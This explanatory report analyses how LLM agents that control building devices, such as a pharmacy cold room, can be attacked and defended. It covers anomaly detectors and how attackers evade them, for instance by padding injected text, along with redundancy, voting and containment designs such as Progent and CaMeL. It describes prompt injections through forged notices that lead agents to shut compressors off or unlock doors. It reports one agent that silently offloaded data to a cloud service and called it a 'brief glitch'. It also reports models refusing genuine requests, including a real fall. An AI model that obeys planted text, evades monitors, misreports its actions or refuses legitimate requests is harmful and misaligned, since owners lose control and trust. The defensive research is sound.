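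The robot study can't be used to estimate p, because its robots shared a prompt and didn't pass the text to each other. Even a good estimate of p could be misleading if one agent has far more contacts than the rest. If the supplier's agent messages the agents of 200 pharmacies, and each has a 20% chance of accepting the message, the attacker can expect to mislead 40 of them in the first round, even if none of them ever contacts another.

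## Can anomaly detection catch these attacks in time?

An anomaly detector learns how a system normally behaves and raises an alarm when something looks too different. It doesn't need a description of a particular attack, so in principle it can catch one that nobody has seen before.

### What a monitor can watch

A monitor in the pharmacy could watch four things.

- Network traffic: which machines connect to each other, when, and how much they send.
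- Device states: the room's temperature, whether the compressor is running and whether the door is locked.
- Tool calls: which tool the agent uses, with what arguments, and what the tool returns.
- Sequences of actions: whether the agent's steps follow a familiar order, such as reading the temperature before changing the setpoint.

Network monitoring works best against attacks that send a lot of traffic. In *Think Fast*, Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2025) ran six machine-learning models on an IoT gateway, which links local devices to the wider network. The models were up to 98% accurate on attacks such as traffic floods, password guessing and port scans (probes for open services). A forged service notice is a single email, and the command it triggers is a single message, so neither changes the traffic much.

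### How a detector learns what is normal

A typical detector learns from records of a period without attacks to score each new event by how unusual it is. The owner then chooses a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. A month has about 720 hours, so an owner who accepts false alarms in 1% of hours sets the threshold just below the scores of the seven most unusual normal hours. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If an attacker was already active while the detector was learning, the detector learns to treat the attack as normal.

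In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor for an agent that schedules machine maintenance. They tested it mainly on simulated jet engines. A model reads an engine's sensors and predicts how many operating cycles it has left. That number can't rise, and it can fall by at most one per cycle, so the monitor compares each prediction with the engine's recent ones and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

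When the researchers set the monitor's threshold by treating every check as separate and aimed for false alarms on 5% of them, one version flagged 14%. The monitor leaves rejected predictions out of its history, so after one false alarm it compares the next predictions with old data and may reject those too. The researchers then set the threshold by running the monitor over whole engine records, and false alarms fell to 3%. This method needs at least 19 attack-free records for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. A pharmacy chain might have 19 similar cold rooms, but a single pharmacy would have to rely on the manufacturer's data.

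### Which attacks leave a trace?

| Channel | What a monitor might notice | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A temperature jump that the room's physics rules out | A slow drift that shifts every sensor equally, which also passes the residual test |
| Device APIs | A command that matches none of the agent's tool calls | A valid command from the agent itself |
| Prompts | A tool call that has nothing to do with the user's request | An action that the user might well have asked for |
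| Memory | A saved fact that contradicts older records | A plausible false fact that no task uses for weeks |
| Digital twin | A growing gap between the forecast and the real room | A false forecast, until the agent has acted on it |
| Messages from other agents | A new sender or an unfamiliar topic | False information from a familiar agent |

Suppose the cold-room agent switches the compressor off at 3 a.m. every night for a 20-minute defrost. One night, a forged notice makes the agent switch it off as usual but leave it off. The shutdown command has its usual sender, time and arguments, so nothing looks wrong until 3:20, when the command to switch the compressor back on doesn't arrive.

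Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how well detectors can identify attacks without access to the content an agent and its tools exchange. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random normal session, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the tool's name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of its reply scored about 0.64. With the full arguments and replies, scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.975.

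The higher scores may overstate how well the detectors work. One language model produced all the attacked sessions in the main dataset, while eight models produced the normal ones, so a detector may partly have learned to recognise that model. Zavrak's detector also judges a session only after it has ended, so it can help an investigator but can't prevent an action such as opening a door.

### Why most alarms would be false

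Suppose one in every 100,000 of an agent's actions results from an attack. A detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal actions. In 100,000 actions it raises about 1,000 false alarms and has a 95% chance of catching the one attack. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of actions that are attacks, r is the share of attacks caught and f is the share of normal actions flagged. Here that gives

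0.00001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00095

or about one real alarm in 1,050. An agent that acts once a minute takes 69 days to perform 100,000 actions, so the pharmacist would get 14 or 15 false alarms a day. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each alarm costs $45 of a maintenance planner's time, which would come to about $45,000 for each attack. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal action in 105,000.

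Monitoring fewer actions reduces false alarms. If the agent operates the door lock 20 times a day, a detector that checks only those commands would raise about 14 false alarms in the same 69 days, but it would miss any attack on the compressor.

Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for computer networks in 2000, but tests of agent detectors still tend to hide it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test samples. They then calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacked, one of their own detectors, with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true alarm.

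The false alarm rate also depended on which normal sessions were tested. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of harmless ones that resembled attacks. An emergency repair in the cold room might set off a false alarm because it, too, resembles an attack.

Detectors also performed poorly when the tools or agent sessions were unfamiliar. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to simulate tools the detector had never seen, its false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for a second detector, which used the order of the tool calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some tool names during training kept the rate for a version of the second detector at 7% or below. But none of the detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions did better than guessing on another.

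One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did generalize to the second collection. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, without reading the outside text. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC there was 0.930, but at a 2% attack rate only 9.6% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share would be 32.0% on the second collection and 5.4% on the first. Such a monitor might also fail to flag the compressor shutdown, because the pharmacist had told the agent to act on safety warnings.

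### Can a language model recognise an abnormal home?

A language model could also check the devices themselves for anomalies. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 samples, half normal and half abnormal. Some were snapshots of a home, such as one with the heating and air conditioning both on. Others were sequences of events, such as a tap left running for hours.

The table shows results for five of the models. F1 combines precision with the share of anomalies caught. The last row is calculated for a program that labels everything abnormal.

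| Model | Snapshots: anomalies caught | Snapshots: normal samples flagged | Snapshots: F1 | Sequences: anomalies caught | Sequences: normal samples flagged | Sequences: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 79.0% | 48.8% | 22.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 73.5% | 91.0% | 78.2% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 68.6% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 59.3% |
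| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1% | 7.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 43.8% | 52.6% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

On sequences, the best F1 score was less than one percentage point higher than the score from flagging every sequence. GPT-5 did much better on snapshots, but at its 5.5% error rate, checking a home once a minute would cause 79 false alarms a day. GPT-5 also wrote some of the normal samples, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

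The models often identified the wrong device even when they detected a problem. In a small test of 100 samples, giving them a few solved examples raised the average F1 to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Most of the anomalies were faults or careless settings, whereas an attacker can try to make the home look normal.

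*TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models also struggled to tell abnormal sequences of agent steps from normal ones, and trained a small model specifically for the task.

### Attackers who study the detector

Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapt to the detector. Baek and colleagues also found little testing of this kind in their survey of agent security.

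Attackers can sometimes adapt to a detector easily. Two of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built had learned to treat short tool replies as a sign of an attack. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text cut the share of attacks caught from 77.1% to 3.3% for one detector and from 68.2% to zero for the other. The researchers didn't test whether the longer text would still fool an agent.

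*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a test of a detector that looks for suspicious wording in an agent's memory. A language model acting as the attacker received the list of warning signs and learned after each attempt whether the detector had caught its note or the note had failed to convince the agent. It succeeded as often as it did with no detector, using short, plain sentences that a real agent might have written.

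Traps do not depend on how an attack is worded. *AgentShield* (2026) gives an agent fake tools that no honest task requires, so any call to one is a sign of compromise. It tested four models against 48 attacks designed to avoid detection, for a total of 1,728 runs. No attack escaped detection on the commercial models, even when the attacker knew the fake tools' names. But GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so this result is based only on the 43 that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. With so small a sample, the true escape rate could still be as high as 7%. A trap also can't catch an attacker who needs only a genuine tool, such as the one that switches off the compressor.

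Checks based on physical limits are harder to defeat with persuasive language, but a patient attacker can stay within the limits. In tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, an attacker who knew the defences evaded a standard statistical detector in 50.4% of checks. A hidden attack could make a healthy engine seem to need maintenance in 52.9% of cases, and their own monitor reduced this to 4.6%. The monitor did much worse when the attacker shifted the predictions a little at a time, because each accepted prediction became part of the history used to judge the next. Against a version that kept only five predictions in its history, this attacker could succeed in 86.8% of cases. Raising the false-alarm target from 5% to 20% lowered that only to 77.5%.

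Some attackers may want to set off the alarm. If every alarm pauses the agent until a person reviews it, an attacker can keep the agent from working by triggering one alarm after another. The pharmacist might eventually switch the detector off.

### How much time is there?

The time available to catch an attack depends on what the agent controls. The table shows Zhan and colleagues' timings from their home-automation system, the speeds of several detectors, and the result of the earlier cold-room calculation.

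| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A solid-state relay, an electronic switch with no moving parts, operates | Under 5 ms |
| A small detector checks a sequence of actions | 32 ms |
| The system carries out, confirms and records a command to a light | 117 ms on average |
| A door lock moves | About 500 ms |
| A language model checks the same sequence of actions | About 540 to 860 ms |
| A motorised valve moves | 1 to 2 seconds |
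| A language model explains a network alarm | Up to 1.5 seconds |
| The cold room warms from 5 °C to 8 °C with the compressor off | About 67 minutes |

The small detector comes from *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), which describes it as 17 to 27 times faster than using a language model as a judge. Jamshidi and colleagues measured the network explanations.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a monitor could intercept a command to a lock or valve, but not to a solid-state relay. After the average 117 ms, a lock would need about 383 ms more to finish moving, which is enough time for the small detector but not for the language model. However, the researchers didn't build such a monitor, and the lock would have to accept a command to stop halfway. For the compressor, even a slow check would leave most of an hour to switch it back on, if someone responds to the alarm.

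A system can instead hold each command until a check has finished. This would protect even a relay, but every false alarm would block or delay a genuine command. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a guard that examines new information before the model takes its next step. In simulated office tasks, the guard cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 20.82% to 0.40%, but it can't undo a tool call that has already run. *ProbGuard* (2025) proposes acting earlier by estimating how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current state and stepping in when that probability falls below a limit the user sets.

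### When the monitor can't see

Zhan and colleagues also switched off the Wi-Fi on the phone that ran one of their agents, which forced the phone to use a USB connection. The phone was out of contact for 35.7 seconds. Restoring the network took almost all of that time, since reconnecting to the MQTT broker took only about 9 ms in a separate test. During the gap, the agent couldn't receive commands or send records of its actions. If it had acted just before the connection failed, the record would have arrived more than half a minute late.

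The researchers say this USB link is mainly a tool for Android developers. An ordinary phone would switch to a mobile network instead, probably faster, so they treat 35.7 seconds as an upper bound. An attacker who can disrupt Wi-Fi could still cause a shorter gap at a chosen moment. The system can at least detect the gap if the agent normally sends a signal every half second, as the phone did in this test. The researchers suggest postponing safety-critical actions while the network is unstable.

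The phone agent's silent switch to a cloud model, mentioned earlier, exposed a different gap. When the researchers sent the agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, its software passed the work to Anthropic's cloud service, and the agent mentioned only a "brief glitch".

The switch showed up only in the phone's DNS lookups, which turn internet names into numerical addresses. The phone looked up Anthropic's service ten times during the test and never in normal use. An attacker could cause the same switch by overloading the local model, and a monitor that watched only the broker would miss it. An alarm for unexpected lookups would reveal that the phone had contacted a cloud service, but not what data it had sent. Zhan and colleagues recommend blocking the switch when the data is sensitive, or making the software record the switch.

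## When do redundancy and diversity help?

A cold room with three thermometers can stay at the right temperature even if one of them is wrong and nobody notices. Using more than one component for the same job is called redundancy. It can keep a system working during an attack, whereas an anomaly detector helps only if someone or something responds to the alarm. But if the three thermometers are identical, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in all three. Diversity reduces this risk by using components that fail for different reasons, such as thermometers that work on different physical principles and send their readings over separate networks.

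### The median of three sensors

Suppose the thermometers read 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 °C. The median, or middle value, is 5.0 °C. If an attacker raises the highest reading by 3 °C, the average rises to 6.0 °C but the median stays at 5.0 °C. However far the attacker moves one reading, the median stays between the other two.

An attacker who controls two of three thermometers can set the median to any value. In general, the median of 2f + 1 sensor readings tolerates f false ones. The median offers no protection when the attacker shifts every reading by the same amount, as in the attack on the digital twin. It also requires a trustworthy program that receives all the readings.

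### Agreement when some agents lie

Without such a program, several agents may have to agree on the temperature, and a compromised agent can tell each of the others something different. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that agreement despite f arbitrary liars requires at least 3f + 1 parties in total if the messages are unsigned, so tolerating one liar takes four parties and tolerating two takes seven. Lamport later wrote that engineers had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one fault.

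To see why three agents aren't enough, suppose A and B are honest and C is compromised. C reports a thermometer reading of 5 °C to A and 9 °C to B. When A and B compare the readings they received, A can't tell whether C sent B a different figure or B is misreporting it, and B has the same problem with A.

Four agents can solve it in two rounds. Each agent sends its reading to the others, then passes on the readings it received. Every agent then has three reports of each other agent's reading and records the majority figure, or an agreed default if no two match. If D tells A and B 5 °C but tells C 9 °C, all three honest agents get two reports of 5 °C and one of 9 °C, so they all record 5 °C. The general method takes f + 1 rounds.

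Signatures make this easier because a liar can no longer alter another agent's message without detection. According to Lamport's note, 2f + 1 parties are then enough. The original work dealt with random faults, for which a simple code was sufficient. An attacker could forge such a code, so IoT-connected agents need cryptographic signatures.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, presents the problem of faulty components as a story about generals with traitors among them. Engineers now call a component "Byzantine" if it may send conflicting messages. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers of multi-robot systems assume by default that some robots are Byzantine.

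The proof assumes that the receiver always knows who sent a message. The broker in Zhan and colleagues' home system accepted whatever name a sender gave, so one attacker could have sent messages as every agent. An attacker who votes under invented identities defeats the method in the same way.

Agents can also agree on a false figure. An honest agent that accepts a forged notice counts as faulty, just like one under an attacker's control. A group of four can tolerate one faulty agent, but a forged notice sent to all four may mislead them all.

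### The common-cause calculation

Suppose three components each fail with probability 0.05, and the vote fails if at least two of them fail. If the failures are independent, the probability is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose some failures have a common cause, such as a power cut that disables all three components. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of a manual for reliability software, describes a simple way to include this. The model assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. If one fifth of each component's failure probability is shared, the common cause has a probability of 0.01, and each component has a probability of about 0.04 of failing by itself. The vote then fails with probability

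0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³) ≈ 1.5%

If the whole failure probability is shared, the three components always fail together and the vote fails 5% of the time, as often as a single component. The table also gives results for five components, where the vote fails if at least three components fail.

| Share of failure probability with a common cause | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails |
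|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Two extra components help a lot when failures are independent, but little when one fifth of failures share a common cause. The common cause alone defeats the vote 1% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't reduce that rate.

These figures describe accidents, and the 1% does not estimate the risk of an attack, because an attacker looks for the shared cause. If one broker login controls all three thermometers, an attacker who steals it can defeat the vote every time. The agents in a cold room may also share a power supply, a software update, a language model or a manual. An owner would do better to list what the existing thermometers have in common before buying another.

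### Programs written separately can fail together

Engineers have tried to make software diverse by having separate teams write programs for the same job and letting the programs vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss the work with each other. They then ran every program on a million random test cases.

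Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed. The students had given surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest. People working separately may make the same mistakes because they find the same things difficult.

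Cost was another obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the method again. But cheaper versions aren't necessarily independent, especially if the same model writes them all.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

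*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

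Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An owner who combines the best models from two companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

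In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

It is hard for a vote that includes weaker models to beat the best model. But if their errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. Shared errors probably account for much of the shortfall.

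*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that voting helped in its experiments because the models in mixed committees made sufficiently different errors. It recommends voting mainly for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and adds that models that judge other models' outputs have been more resistant to prompt injection when used in committees. The benefit therefore depends on the models and the task, and an owner would have to measure it for the decisions their agents make.

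### Injections that work on several models

Exam questions reveal accidental errors, but an attacker can search for text that fools several models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios included office software, programming and home automation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

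The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded across nine models and 21 scenarios.

Suppose an owner lets three models vote on each command, and an attack that beats the strongest has a 60% chance of working on each of the other two. The attacker needs only one of those two for a majority. If the two results are independent, the chance of getting it is

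1 − 0.4² = 84%

Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. If a system took a majority vote among Claude Opus 4.5 and two of those models, it could carry out an attacker's command that Claude Opus 4.5 alone would have rejected.

Attackers in the competition had more help than usual. They could see the conversation before the injection and knew which action to cause. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

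### Simple detectors and language models in a smart home

The models in these tests all did the same kind of work. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with much simpler detectors. Two researchers acted out scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of the 17 scored scenarios, the correct response was to do nothing, for example because someone was talking to another person, the television was playing a command, or a yoga pose looked like a fall. The other three were a real fall and two genuine commands.

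The simple detectors reacted to wake words, body positions or text on a screen. The language models were multimodal (able to process images or sound as well as text) and could act, refuse or ask the user. The table leaves out some prompt variants.

| Set-up | Acted when it shouldn't have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
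| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with sound and video | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Vote among three samples | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A judge choosing between two models' decisions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A program that never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detectors acted on everything, while the models refused or questioned nearly every genuine request. All nine set-ups that used language models missed the real fall. The most accurate of the nine, at 82.4%, used three specialists to check who was being spoken to, whether the action was safe and whether the user had authorised it. The specialists voted to block every action, so a program that never acts would score the same.

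Voting didn't help because it repeated the same bias. In separate tests, the vision model's decisions barely changed over five runs, so asking it again would rarely correct a mistake. The model with sound and video, however, changed its decision between runs in 16 of 17 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its frequent questions to the user reflected instability rather than caution.

The detectors and the vision model were right on different cases. The detectors were right on the three that called for action, and the vision model was right on 13 of the other 14. A system that always chose the correct one of the two would be right in 16 of 17 cases, or 94.1%.

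That figure is an upper bound because choosing correctly would require knowing the answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues did not build a program to make the choice. The result is also weak evidence of how useful the detectors are, since they acted in every scenario. A program that always acts and one that never acts would together reach 100% by the same method, although neither uses any information about the room.

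The detector baseline was also idealised, because the researchers wrote down what a conventional detector would do in each scene instead of running real ones. A real detector would miss some falls and might ignore some of the misleading scenes. The sample is also very small. A system that responded correctly to 63% of genuine requests would still fail all three in the sample about 5% of the time.

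Zhang and colleagues suggest using a sensitive physical sensor to detect possible falls and a language model to filter out false alarms. In their own test, every language model set-up would have filtered out the real fall. A safer version would let the model ask the resident a question but not cancel the alarm, and would call for help if nobody answered.

### What should happen when components disagree?

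A majority vote is only one way to combine decisions. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two separate programs controlled the wing flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On some Swedish railways, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

An owner could likewise require two different checks to approve any command that opens the cold-room door. Suppose each check approves 5% of harmful commands and blocks 10% of genuine ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows two possible rules.

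| Rule | Harmful commands approved | Genuine commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must approve | 0.25% | 19% |
| Either check can approve | 9.75% | 1% |

Requiring both approvals suits the door, which can usually stay locked while someone calls the pharmacist. It also prevents weak models from outvoting a strong one, since the attacker has to beat the strong one too. But an attacker who can make either check refuse can block every genuine command. For the compressor, refusing to act may be as harmful as acting, because the stock spoils if the room gets too warm or too cold.

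### More components mean more entry points

An added component needs software, a network connection and often a login, and an attacker can exploit any of them. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds parts that can fail. Whether redundancy makes an agent system less secure depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose each of three agents has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker who needs two of them to win a vote succeeds 0.7% of the time. But if all three agents can see the pharmacy's camera, an attacker who wants the pictures needs only one of them. The chance of that is

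1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

almost three times the risk with one agent.

Links between agents add more routes for attack. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 kinds of attack specific to multi-agent systems. In a system of six agents, injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four design changes cut that to 4.2%. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, a robot with its own model call still obeyed the planted text, and the false warning built up in the memory it shared with the other robots.

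*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured both the benefit and the risk of adding a different model. Three agents answered hard mathematics problems, then revised their answers after reading each other's. The table compares three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with groups in which gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy.

| Group | Changed answers that became or stayed wrong | Final accuracy of the honest agents |
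|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Two copies and an honest different model | 35% | 71% |
| Two copies and a hostile different model | 90% | 22% |

The researchers calculate the highest probability of the new model turning hostile at which adding it still does more good than harm. Based on the share of harmful changes, the limit is about 98%, because a hostile model raised that share only slightly above its level with three copies. Based on final accuracy, the limit is only 29 ÷ (29 + 20), or about 59%, because the honest model adds 29 percentage points and the hostile one removes 20.

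If only accuracy mattered, even 59% would make adding a model worthwhile in most cases. But an unlocked door is harder to undo than a wrong answer in mathematics, and an attacker may choose to compromise the new model precisely because its output influences the other models.

Including a different model, gpt-oss-120b, as an honest agent also helped when one copy of Llama was already hostile. Of the problems that all the honest agents first answered correctly, the share on which at least one of them later switched to a wrong answer fell from 31% to 6%. Those honest agents include gpt-oss-120b itself, so some of the improvement may come from its own ability rather than its effect on Llama.

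In the cold room, a second model that reads the same emails and sensor data would give attackers another entry point without adding new evidence. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would be more useful, especially if it doesn't use the broker and the agent can't change its settings. An attacker would have to reach that thermometer as well, and a forged notice wouldn't affect its reading.

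## How can the damage be contained when an agent is fooled?

A separate thermometer can warn the pharmacist, but it can't stop the agent from sending a harmful command. Containment limits what the agent can do once an attacker has misled it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as completely untrusted. It compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email; the operating system still has to protect everyone else's files when that happens. The owner of the cold room can likewise ask what could happen if an attacker chose every command the agent sends.

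### Permissions for one task at a time

Account settings like Home Assistant's determine which devices an agent can ever reach. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also sets new permissions for each task, covering both the tool and the values in a command. Suppose the pharmacist asks the agent to keep the room at 5 °C and summarise the supplier's latest service report, in which an attacker has planted an order to unlock the door.

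1. A language model reads the pharmacist's request and the list of tools, but nothing from outside. It writes a policy that allows the agent to read the temperature, read service reports and choose a setpoint from 3 to 7 °C. The policy has no rule for the lock.
2. An ordinary program compares every tool call with the policy. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule.
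3. The agent reads the report and tries to unlock the door. The program blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to write the summary.
4. A task sometimes turns out to need another tool, so a language model can propose a new policy after a tool call. It first decides whether a change is needed without reading the tool's result, which might contain an attacker's text. Only then does it read the result and write the new policy.
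5. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy allows nothing extra. Any other change needs approval.

If the planted order also fools the model that writes the policy, the solver finds that the new policy allows a call to the lock, and the change waits for approval. The owner can also write permanent rules that no task policy can override.

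With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in a second set. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies in AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures in the second set involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete rules, and Progent let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks in AutoDojo.

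Shi and colleagues report that their agents remained about as useful with Progent as without it. Wang and colleagues found that Progent made agents less useful on tasks that required them to act on what they discovered along the way. A GPT-4o-mini agent with Progent completed fewer than 30% of these tasks. It finished in 79% of the usual time, but only because Progent ended many tasks early by refusing calls.

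Progent's automatic step has another weakness in a building. Shi and colleagues consider it safe to remove permissions without approval, which is usually true in an office. But a forged notice might lead the policy model to remove the permission to switch the compressor on. The solver would accept that change because the new policy grants no new permissions, and the room would warm up.

### Keeping outside text away from the plan

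Progent lets the agent read an attacker's text and then checks what the agent does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts as two language models, an interpreter that runs the plan, and labels on the data. Suppose the pharmacist asks the agent to put the next service date from the supplier's report in her calendar.

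1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program: fetch the report, extract the date, add the date to the calendar.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the report. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the report and returns a date. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the date with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the date inherits these labels.
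5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's rules. One rule might be that no value from an email may become a setpoint.

An order to unlock the door has no effect here because no line of the program operates the lock. At worst, the quarantined model returns the wrong date.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design on groups of agents with five different models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Almost all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had rates of 36.1% and 24.6% without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. The attacks were a fixed set, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect those attacks more than the model.

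The loss in usefulness was larger. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a report mentions an unexpected fault, the program can't add a step to investigate it. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. In a pharmacy with two cold rooms, the same error could cause one room to be controlled using the other's temperature.

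Some tasks don't fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. "Restart the compressor as described in the manual" is such a task, because the planning model can't write the steps without reading the manual.

### Why false facts still get through

Both mechanisms restrict which actions outside text can cause, but neither establishes whether the text is true. Wang and colleagues tested Progent against five kinds of attack, and the table shows how each applies to the cold room.

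| Attack | Example in the cold room | Effect of Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another action | The agent should read the temperature but unlocks the door | Attacks almost never succeed |
| Abuse of delegated instructions | The agent follows a checklist to which an attacker has added "unlock the door" | Attacks almost never succeed |
| Changed value | A false specification sheet gives the storage temperature as 7 °C | Little improvement |
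| False condition | The agent should switch the compressor off if it leaks, and a notice falsely reports a leak | Little improvement |
| Corrupted reasoning | Planted text makes the agent use the lowest of several readings instead of the highest | Little improvement |

In the last three rows, the agent calls a tool that its task requires. A range check would reject a setpoint of 12 °C but accept one of 7 °C. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

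CaMeL has the same difficulty with conditions. If the pharmacist's request is "switch the compressor off if the report says it is leaking", the planning model writes a program with two branches, and a false report causes the harmful one to run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, since the user's own request created both branches.

Labels may not reveal the problem either. The command "off" contains no text from the report, so a check on the labels of its arguments would find nothing suspicious. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that follow data but not branches are not enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode also labels branches, which would let the owner block any shutdown that depends on an email. However, this rule would also block a shutdown prompted by a genuine emailed warning.

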